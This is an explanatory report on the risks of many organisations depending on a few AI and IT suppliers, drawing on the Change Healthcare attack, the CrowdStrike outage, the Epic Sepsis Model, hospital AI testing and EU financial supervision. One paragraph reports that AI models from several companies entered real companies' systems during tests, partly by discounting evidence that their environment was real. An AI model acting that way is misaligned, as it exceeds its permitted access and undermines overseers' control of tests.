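*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a mixture of AI suppliers in a simulated freight market. Each of 50 agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had to hire one of 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents chose the same haulier, and for a given set of hauliers, models from all three suppliers favoured that same one.

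The favourite was usually a sensible choice. In one market it was the cheapest of the reliable, established hauliers. But it couldn't carry everyone's goods, so it turned customers away and raised its prices, which pushed agents towards other companies. The three most popular hauliers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce.

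With the agents split among the three suppliers, the final share was 41%, compared with 46% in a larger set of runs using only OpenAI's model. The mixed version had only five runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Showing agents how much capacity each haulier had left cut the share to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' gains. When models agree because they see the same facts, giving them a missing fact can help more than adding another supplier.

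### Do people absorb the models' errors?

If people adopt the models' mistakes, human judgement will stop being an independent check. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined whether people do this on the forecasting website Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

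However, the 0.77 overstates how much faulty reasoning the models share. If two people independently forecast a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss, both are off by the same amount in the same direction each time, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models may well be unusually similar, but that comparison is only fair if researchers measured the human errors in the same way.

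Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but this could be because both moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the actual outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

That is weak evidence of safety. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It used the first human forecast from February 2023 onwards, when many people had barely started using ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. A junior accountant who trusts the software's answer more than their own might be more likely to copy it.

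### Why separate models can fail alike

Different companies' models may share mistakes because they learned from similar data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why several models trained on one dataset fail on the same case. When the failure comes from random choices made during training, training again with new random choices may produce a model that gets the case right, but training more models on the same data won't help if the data don't contain the necessary information.

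Suppose a medical condition affects one patient in 1,000. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no one with the condition (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on that dataset may then miss it. With 5,000 patients, the chance falls to 0.7%. If three suppliers each collected data on their own 1,000 patients, the chance that all three datasets would lack a case is only about 5% (0.37³). For rare cases, whether suppliers collect their own data can therefore matter more than whether they are separate companies.

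Models can also inherit weaknesses from each other. Developers often train a model on the output of another, called the "teacher", in a method known as distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) that models with the same teacher tend to share more weaknesses.

### What buying from several suppliers achieves

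Having several suppliers helps most when one of them stops working altogether. Suppose five of the ten hospitals use one supplier and five use another, and each supplier has a 5% chance of an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, all ten hospitals lose their AI in 1 month in 400, compared with 1 in 20 if they shared a single supplier. The chance that at least five lose it rises from 5% to almost 10%, because an outage at either supplier is now enough. If the correlation between the suppliers' outages is 0.5, perhaps because they rent the same data centres, all ten lose it in 1 month in 38.

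A hospital can also run two models on every case and have a doctor review the cases where they disagree. Suppose each model is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 1%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, about 0.6% of all cases contain an error that the doctor never sees. That is still far below the 2% error rate of a single model, and the doctor reviews only about 2.4% of cases.

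A less accurate second model may be the better choice if its errors overlap less with the first model's. If the second model were wrong in 4% of cases, but its errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with the first model's, both would be wrong in about 0.35% of cases. The doctor would have to settle more than twice as many disagreements. This is consistent with the job-market result, where each firm relied on a single model and accuracy counted for more. To find such a model, a buyer would have to run the candidates on its own past cases and compare their mistakes case by case, since overall accuracy scores don't show which cases a model gets wrong.

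Using models from different suppliers does not prevent shared errors if the models receive the same faulty information. If someone files a blood test under the wrong patient's name, two models can agree on a diagnosis that is wrong for that patient, and their agreement may make the doctor less likely to check.

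## Failures that spread through a shared supplier

The most damaging recent failure of a shared supplier in US health care was at Change Healthcare, the country's largest claims clearinghouse. A clearinghouse checks a patient's insurance, passes the hospital's or doctor's bill to the insurer and helps send the payment back. About 189,000 medical providers used Change's software and services, according to the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (2024).

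On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised login details to enter a Change remote-access portal. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The intruders moved through Change's systems and copied data, and on 21 February they encrypted the systems and demanded a ransom. This account comes from *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). Witty, the chief executive of Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, decided to pay the ransom. UnitedHealth also disconnected Change from everyone else, which kept the malware from spreading to other companies but also stopped the claims.

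Recovery was slow because Change had not isolated its backup systems from its main network, so the attack hit both. UnitedHealth still had usable older copies of the data, but it built a new data centre network to run them on. Nearly all pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March. Medical claims were close to normal by 1 May, partly because UnitedHealth had sent customers to Change's competitors. Change was still restoring some services at the end of August. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*, the final count of people whose data the attack exposed was about 192.7 million. That is more than half the US population.

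### Late payments and lost payments

Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered a survey in the third week of the outage. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, 94% reported financial harm, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Three-quarters reported direct effects on patients, such as delays in insurers' approval of treatment. Badly hit hospitals had more reason to respond, so the shares among all hospitals may be lower.

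Most of the missing money probably arrived late. At 476 hospitals that received federal relief, Medicare revenue rose above its 2023 level in April and May as delayed claims went through, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. But a practice has to pay its staff on time even if its insurers pay late. In the first quarter of 2024, hospitals of every size fell short of expected revenue by similar proportions, 16.5% to 17.9%. Large hospitals typically hold four to ten months of cash, whereas 55% of doctors in a survey cited by the Office of Financial Research had used their own money to cover their practice's expenses.

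Emergency aid after the Change Healthcare attack did not reliably reach the organisations that needed it. Only 11% of US hospitals received money from Medicare's relief programme, according to *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025). Their Medicare revenue had fallen by an average of 66% over six weeks, and most received more than they had lost. More than 300 other hospitals lost a comparable or larger share of their revenue but received nothing. These hospitals were more often rural and independent. UnitedHealth lent providers $9.03 billion during 2024. The attack cost the company $3.09 billion that year, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* (Becker's Hospital Review).

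### What the takeover contributed

UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, had bought Change for $13 billion in October 2022. The Justice Department had sued to stop the deal that February, arguing that UnitedHealth could exploit rival insurers' data and would gain a monopoly in software that checks claims. A judge rejected the case, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group completes $13 billion deal to acquire Change Healthcare* (2022). The department did not mention the risk of an outage when it announced the lawsuit. The American Hospital Association (2022) had come somewhat closer to identifying that risk when it warned of "a massive concentration of sensitive health care data" under one owner.

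Change was already critical before the takeover. About half of Americans' health insurance claims passed through it each year, according to the Justice Department's announcement. It handled only about 6% of payments, by Witty's estimate, but insurers can't pay claims they haven't received. Its contracts with more than a third of its clients had exclusivity clauses, which UnitedHealth waived after the attack. Some insurers accepted claims only through Change, so even hospitals that used a competing clearinghouse could not bill them while Change was down.

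The security weakness also came from the old company. The criminals entered through a legacy Change server that UnitedHealth was still upgrading, according to the company's written answers in the Senate Finance Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. The server lacked multi-factor authentication, which UnitedHealth's policy required. The takeover didn't create this weakness, but UnitedHealth had owned Change for 16 months by the time of the attack and had plenty of time to fix it. The Office of Financial Research suggests that Change's earlier acquisitions left it with disparate systems that were difficult to integrate and drew resources away from security, which may have made the fix harder.

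UnitedHealth argues that its ownership helped because it could put its resources into the recovery. This is plausible, since an independent Change, with revenue of $3.4 billion in 2021, could hardly have absorbed a $3.09 billion loss while lending its customers $9 billion. Incomplete integration may also have limited the damage. The attack never reached UnitedHealth's other businesses, and one of them, Optum, used its own back-up system to keep some providers' claims moving.

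On this evidence, Change's position in the market explains most of the attack's reach, since it would have been the clearinghouse between the same hospitals and insurers even without the merger. The takeover mainly affected how long the weakness lasted and how much money was available after the attack.

### When an outage leads to a takeover

The outage may also have caused consolidation. The Office of Financial Research reports that a few financially stressed providers closed or had to sell to a stronger operator. If that happens often, the causal chain in the argument about AI can also run in reverse, with a shared supplier's failure leading to acquisitions.

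One sale drew particular attention because the buyer, Optum, belonged to UnitedHealth. In March 2024 Oregon let Optum buy the Corvallis Clinic without the usual full review, and a senator later suggested that the attack had helped force the sale. The attack might have hastened the approval, but it did not start the sale, because the parties had notified the state of the deal in December 2023, two months before the attack. The clinic's doctors had already taken a 15% pay cut in 2022. The Oregon Health Authority's *Final Emergency Exemption Determination* (2024) cites the threat of immediate insolvency and does not mention the attack. The clinic declined to tell OPB (2024), Oregon's public broadcaster, whether it used Change, and UnitedHealth said that the price had not changed.

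### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to large organisations. The outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), including every airline on the list, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

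CrowdStrike's Falcon software uses AI to detect attacks, but the fault was in an ordinary configuration file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it step by step:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of detection rule that could check 21 pieces of information. The program that ran the rules supplied only 20.
2. The early rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to look it up. Every test used rules of this kind too.
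3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field. The software that checked the rule before release assumed that all 21 values would be there, and passed it.
4. Customers' computers tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the file to its customers without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download a correction, so someone had to repair each one by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

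Parametrix (2024), which sells insurance against such outages, put the Fortune 500's direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost the most as a group ($1.9 billion), and airlines the most per company ($143 million). Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. These figures are rough because they come from a model the company produced within a week.

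The effect on hospitals is better documented. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. One of their two methods counted failures in the connections hospitals use to share health records. There were 128 on the day of the update, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks, so coincidence can explain very little of the increase.

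Most of the affected services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 related directly to patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. The study covered only systems connected to the public internet at hospitals that used Epic's records software, so it would have missed a crashed computer on a ward. It also did not measure whether patients came to harm.

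### Cloud and AI outages

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, Amazon's cloud business lost contact with an important database service in its Northern Virginia region. Amazon attributes the outage to a timing error in the automated system that maintains the database's internet address. One part of the system wrote an outdated version of the address, and another deleted that version as obsolete, leaving the database with no address. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until about 14 hours after the outage began. The outage affected services including Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank.

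A customer with a working copy of its systems in another Amazon region could have avoided much of this disruption without using a second supplier. But a copy costs money to maintain, and it helps only if the customer has already tested switching to it.

A month later, a failure at Cloudflare, which many websites use to block attacks and deliver pages quickly, affected two competing AI suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a change to one of Cloudflare's databases doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then had more entries than Cloudflare's software could handle, and servers across its network failed. The fault was much like CrowdStrike's. For about three hours, many users could reach neither OpenAI's ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude. A firm that paid for both as a precaution could have lost both at once.

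AI suppliers also cause some of their own outages. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network, and at the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI's report gives error rates but not what customers lost. The outage probably caused a short delay for someone drafting an email, but the loss would be larger for a firm whose agents process invoices overnight, especially if it no longer had staff who could do the work by hand.

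An AI service can also keep running while its answers get worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults that degraded some of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of task. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests had not detected the problem that users were reporting. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but a user who gets one poor answer has little reason to suspect the supplier's servers.

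### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a quiet shared error in medical AI. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and included it in its records software. The model repeatedly scores each patient in hospital, and a high score can alert staff that sepsis may be developing. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy.

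Wong and colleagues (2021) carried out such a test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Their main measure was the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63%.

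At the score the hospital used for alerts, the results were:

| | Number of hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model gave an alert | 6,971 |
| Patient developed sepsis and the model gave an alert | 843 |
| Patient developed sepsis and the model gave no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already started treatment in many of the cases it correctly flagged. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

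This was a single health system, and the model may have done better elsewhere. A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model's accuracy varied considerably between them. A good result at one hospital therefore doesn't guarantee a good result at another that uses the same model.

The model's behaviour could still change at many hospitals at once. When COVID-19 reached the US in 2020, the daily number of sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But staff at all the hospitals had to deal with the extra alerts during the same few weeks, when they had the least time to check them.

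Another study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), explains why the model could look accurate without being much help. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

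Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed how the model defined the onset of sepsis, made it rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make errors less uniform across hospitals, but each hospital then has its own version to test, and a small hospital may not have enough staff or sepsis cases to do that well.

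Similar failures at different companies may have separate causes. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google each entered real companies' systems during tests, according to Anthropic, CNN and The Indian Express. Anthropic attributed its cases partly to a configuration mistake that connected the tests to the internet and partly to its models discounting evidence that their environment was real. If the other companies' models also discounted such evidence, similar training could be a common cause, and switching suppliers would offer little protection. If the only problem was that testers failed to isolate their tests, the companies made separate mistakes, though similar testing methods may have led to them.

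### Which failures a second supplier would have softened

These cases fall into four types: outages, bad updates, security breaches and shared misjudgements. The table sorts them by cause because the types overlap. For example, a bad update often causes an outage.

| Type | Case | How soon customers could notice | Would a second supplier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Amazon, October 2025 | Within minutes | Yes, if it was ready to take over |
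| Bad update | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Within minutes | Partly, if it protected some of the computers |
| Bad update | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Within minutes | Yes, but a second AI supplier might not have |
| Bad update | Claude's degraded answers, 2025 | Days to weeks | Yes, if someone compared the answers |
| Security breach | Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Nine days after the break-in | For some claims, but not for the stolen data |
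| Shared misjudgement | Epic Sepsis Model | Years | Only if its errors were different and someone compared the results |

Hospitals struggled to switch to a second supplier during the Change outage, when they most needed one. To keep billing, a hospital also needed its insurers to accept claims by another route. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, 67% of hospitals said switching clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult. UnitedHealth now encourages customers to have at least two channels, but if both clearinghouses hold the same patient records, thieves could steal them from either one.

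A staged rollout can limit the damage from a bad update more than a second supplier can. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the computers that later crashed, and waited, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when they receive such updates. But security updates protect against new attacks, so customers who wait are exposed for longer. Staging would not have caught the sepsis model's errors, because nobody notices a missed diagnosis in the first hour.

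### Repairs and prevented failures

A shared supplier can also fix a fault for everyone. CrowdStrike updated all recent Windows versions of its program with a check that stops the program from reading a value that isn't there. If a thousand hospitals had written their own security software, each would have had to find and fix its own mistakes. Epic could revise its sepsis model once for all its customers, although each hospital still had to adopt the new version.

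How fast a central repair works depends on where the software runs. Amazon could fix its database without touching customers' computers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair theirs in person, one by one. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries that rely on physical computers took longer to recover. Most firms reach AI models over the internet, so a supplier can usually withdraw a bad version quickly once it knows about the problem, but discovering the problem can take a long time, as it did with the sepsis model.

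Incident reports also leave out the failures that a shared supplier prevented. UnitedHealth told the Senate that it had more than 1,300 people working on information security, spent about $300 million a year on it and blocked more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. The number of blocked intrusions is weak evidence of prevented failures, because many such attempts are automated and would fail against ordinary defences. The staff and budget are stronger evidence, since a ten-doctor practice can afford nothing comparable. Criminals still got in through one portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

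To find out whether shared systems fail less overall, researchers would need to know how many hours of service hospitals lose with shared systems and with separate ones, including in small local failures that never make the news. No one collects this data for US hospitals. Tully and colleagues know of no government body, company or trade association that can monitor hospitals' technology nationally in near real time, and they detected the CrowdStrike disruption only because they were already looking for ransomware.

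## Oversight when few suppliers serve an industry

A shared misjudgement can last for years, as the Epic Sepsis Model's did, unless someone looks for it. The supplier, its customers or a public authority can look, and some of this work is easier when there are few suppliers. An authority with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three suppliers, but with 300 suppliers, each inspector would have to cover five. A large supplier can also afford more safety staff than a small one, and one correction can reach all its customers.

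Customers of a dominant supplier may be unable to see how its product works or to insist on changes. Regulators may hesitate to take a product off the market when a whole industry needs it. Inspectors who use the same AI as the firms they inspect may miss the same errors those firms miss.

Larger safety budgets are the least dependable of the supposed advantages. UnitedHealth, for example, had a large security budget, but criminals still broke into Change Healthcare. A supplier with few rivals also loses fewer customers when its safety work is poor, so it has less reason to spend the money well.

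### What hospitals check for themselves

The best data on customers' own checks come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office, covers software that estimates a patient's risk of, for example, developing sepsis or missing an appointment. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used such software through their electronic health record (EHR) system, up from 66% in 2023. Of the 2024 users, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, 52% from another company and 50% from their own staff, and many used more than one source.

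A model that works well at one hospital can do badly at another, so it matters whether hospitals test models on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025), using the survey's 2023 round, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them this way for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health summarised this as fewer than half of hospitals evaluating bias, which probably overstates the problem. According to the federal brief, 73% of hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for bias that year, and 44% had tested all or most of them. By 2024, the share testing all or most models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

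The table shows the 2024 results by type of hospital. The last three columns give the share of AI-using hospitals that ran each check on all or most of their models.

| | Use predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
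| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Hospitals with more than 100 beds test models for accuracy at similar rates whatever their size, but hospitals that belong to a system are much more likely to test than independent ones, and the gap is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Hospital consolidation therefore seems to be associated with more testing. However, the survey asks about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a system with 20 hospitals could test a model once and have all 20 report it, which is less reassuring than 20 separate tests.

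The evidence is less clear on whether relying on the EHR vendor discourages testing. ACDIS's *61% of hospitals using AI-systems do not evaluate models for bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found hospitals relying on the vendor's models were less likely to test them. Yet in the 2024 data, 80% of AI-using hospitals with the leading EHR vendor tested accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other vendors. The leading vendor's customers tend to be larger and richer, and neither comparison isolates the vendor's own effect.

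Hospitals also seem to test AI least where its use is growing fastest. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Among hospitals using AI, the share that used it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

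All these figures rely on hospitals' own answers, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Among hospitals using AI, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy testing and 21% about bias testing. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, so a "don't know" suggests that testing isn't routine there. The survey also doesn't cover how good the tests were, or whether a hospital ever stopped using a model that failed one.

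### The US disclosure rule for medical AI

A hospital can test a model without knowing how the vendor built it, but it will know less about what might go wrong. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health records software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with the software. These include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the vendor tested it and its known limits. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

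On 26 October 2026 the federal health IT office, ONC, issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement and vendors' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. The December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 but still drops the AI disclosures.

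According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The blog replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, as some public commenters had also said. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. The FDA doesn't review many of the tools built into health records, so only the nondiscrimination rule remains for those tools.

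ONC also predicts in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower certification costs will bring in more vendors and give hospitals more choice. This is plausible in principle, because writing a disclosure costs a small vendor about as much as a large one. But a new vendor's main obstacle is the cost to hospitals of leaving their current vendor, which the rule does little to change. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the whole rule's savings at $108.1 million a year, and the AI disclosures account for only part of that.

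A disclosure rule also costs little per customer in a concentrated market. If Epic spent $100,000 documenting a model that all 2,784 hospitals in the Emory study could use, the cost would be about $36 per hospital. If each hospital instead spent $2,000 of staff time getting the same facts through its own contract, the total would be about $5.6 million. A large hospital system might get those facts without a rule, but a 50-bed hospital that can't afford to change vendors has little bargaining power.

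### Customers with bargaining power

Medicare, the largest buyer of health care in the US, has more leverage. Since 2026 it has run a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes pilot records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

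In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 ÷ 38). This shows how much the decisions depended on human review, in a scheme that pays vendors partly from the savings on denials. It isn't an error rate, since a cautious system should pass doubtful cases to a person. A powerful customer with several suppliers could collect this information and demand corrections. Patients and doctors had no such power, and learned of the demands only because of the lawsuit.

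The Pentagon and Anthropic, its supplier, disagreed about who should control Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

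In upholding Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

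The ruling matters for all shared systems because a supplier that can correct a model for everyone can also change or restrict it for everyone. A hospital may welcome this control when the supplier repairs a fault but object when it withdraws a function the hospital needs. The hospital could avoid that control by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but its staff would then have to install every correction.

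The dispute also shows that suppliers sometimes oversee their customers, since Anthropic was trying to limit what the Pentagon could do with its model. Few customers could have fought over the terms as the Pentagon did. It could exclude a leading supplier because other companies sell comparable models.

### Withdrawing a product that everyone uses

An authority can credibly threaten to ban a product only if customers can switch to another supplier. If a supplier has 10% of a market, its rivals can absorb all its customers by growing 11%, but if it has 90%, they would have to grow tenfold. A fault that would justify withdrawing the small supplier's product might therefore lead only to a warning for the large one, even if it harmed patients at the same rate.

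The claims that stopped when UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare show how disruptive a withdrawal can be. Withdrawing an AI model would be easier where customers have a tested substitute or staff who can still do the work by hand. A partial withdrawal can also be enough. For example, a hospital could turn off a faulty sepsis alert without replacing its records system, if the vendor allows it.

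There is less evidence for the worry that reviewers will depend on the model under review. The evidence comes from tests in which models favoured answers like their own, not from a failed inspection. Authorities that don't use the same model can still become dependent on suppliers if only the suppliers have the necessary expertise. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* covers an argument that this is happening in the EU, and that it could give established companies more influence over how the rules work in practice.

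### How finance supervises shared suppliers

Financial authorities have gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. Each bank, insurer or other financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers.
2. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, use the registers to work out which suppliers the sector depends on most. They consider how much damage a failure would do and how easily firms could replace the supplier.
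3. They designate those suppliers as critical, and joint teams of examiners inspect them and recommend changes.
4. If a supplier ignores a serious recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it.

Suppliers that refuse to cooperate with an examination face daily penalties of up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. The recommendations aren't binding, so the authorities have to rely mainly on their power over the suppliers' customers. If most banks depend on a supplier, an order to stop using it would be hard to carry out.

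ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025. The list includes 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The rest include data centre operators, telecoms companies and suppliers of financial data. No dedicated AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list.

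DORA does partly cover AI models, however. Google develops its own models and sells them through its cloud business, which is designated under DORA. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, examiners supervise the host but not the developer, so they could investigate an outage at the host more easily than a change that made the model's answers worse. If a bank buys directly from a developer for an important function, the contract must still give the bank audit rights and a way to exit.

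Direct supervision of AI developers now looks likely. Officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated developers could come under DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) also reports that supervisors expect this. Until the authorities designate a developer, banks' contracts remain the main check under DORA. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them.

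Designating a supplier for oversight doesn't guarantee that regulators can control it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' power over cloud providers could still be limited. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that more than a year after the first designations, speakers were still urging the authorities to act on large technology companies' slow or poor security patches.

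The UK has a similar scheme for "critical third parties", with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England and two other regulators can then require them to test their resilience and report serious incidents. An AI developer could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. But in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers and urged it to name critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

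The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities internationally but can't designate suppliers or impose rules. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its report, identified dependence on a few AI suppliers as one of the main ways AI could destabilise finance, along with similar behaviour by many firms, cyberattacks and poorly governed models. Its 2025 follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking this dependence and lacked comparable data. DORA's registers could help, but they list contracts, and a bank may not know which model runs inside software it buys.

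In the US, no authority examines AI suppliers on behalf of all hospitals the way the EU authorities do for banks.

### Why merger review misses serial small deals

If acquisitions help tie an industry to a few suppliers, competition authorities could in principle block some of them. But US law requires companies to report a takeover in advance only above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025). A roll-up that bought 48 accounting firms from separate owners for $20 million each would spend $960 million without having to report any of the deals.

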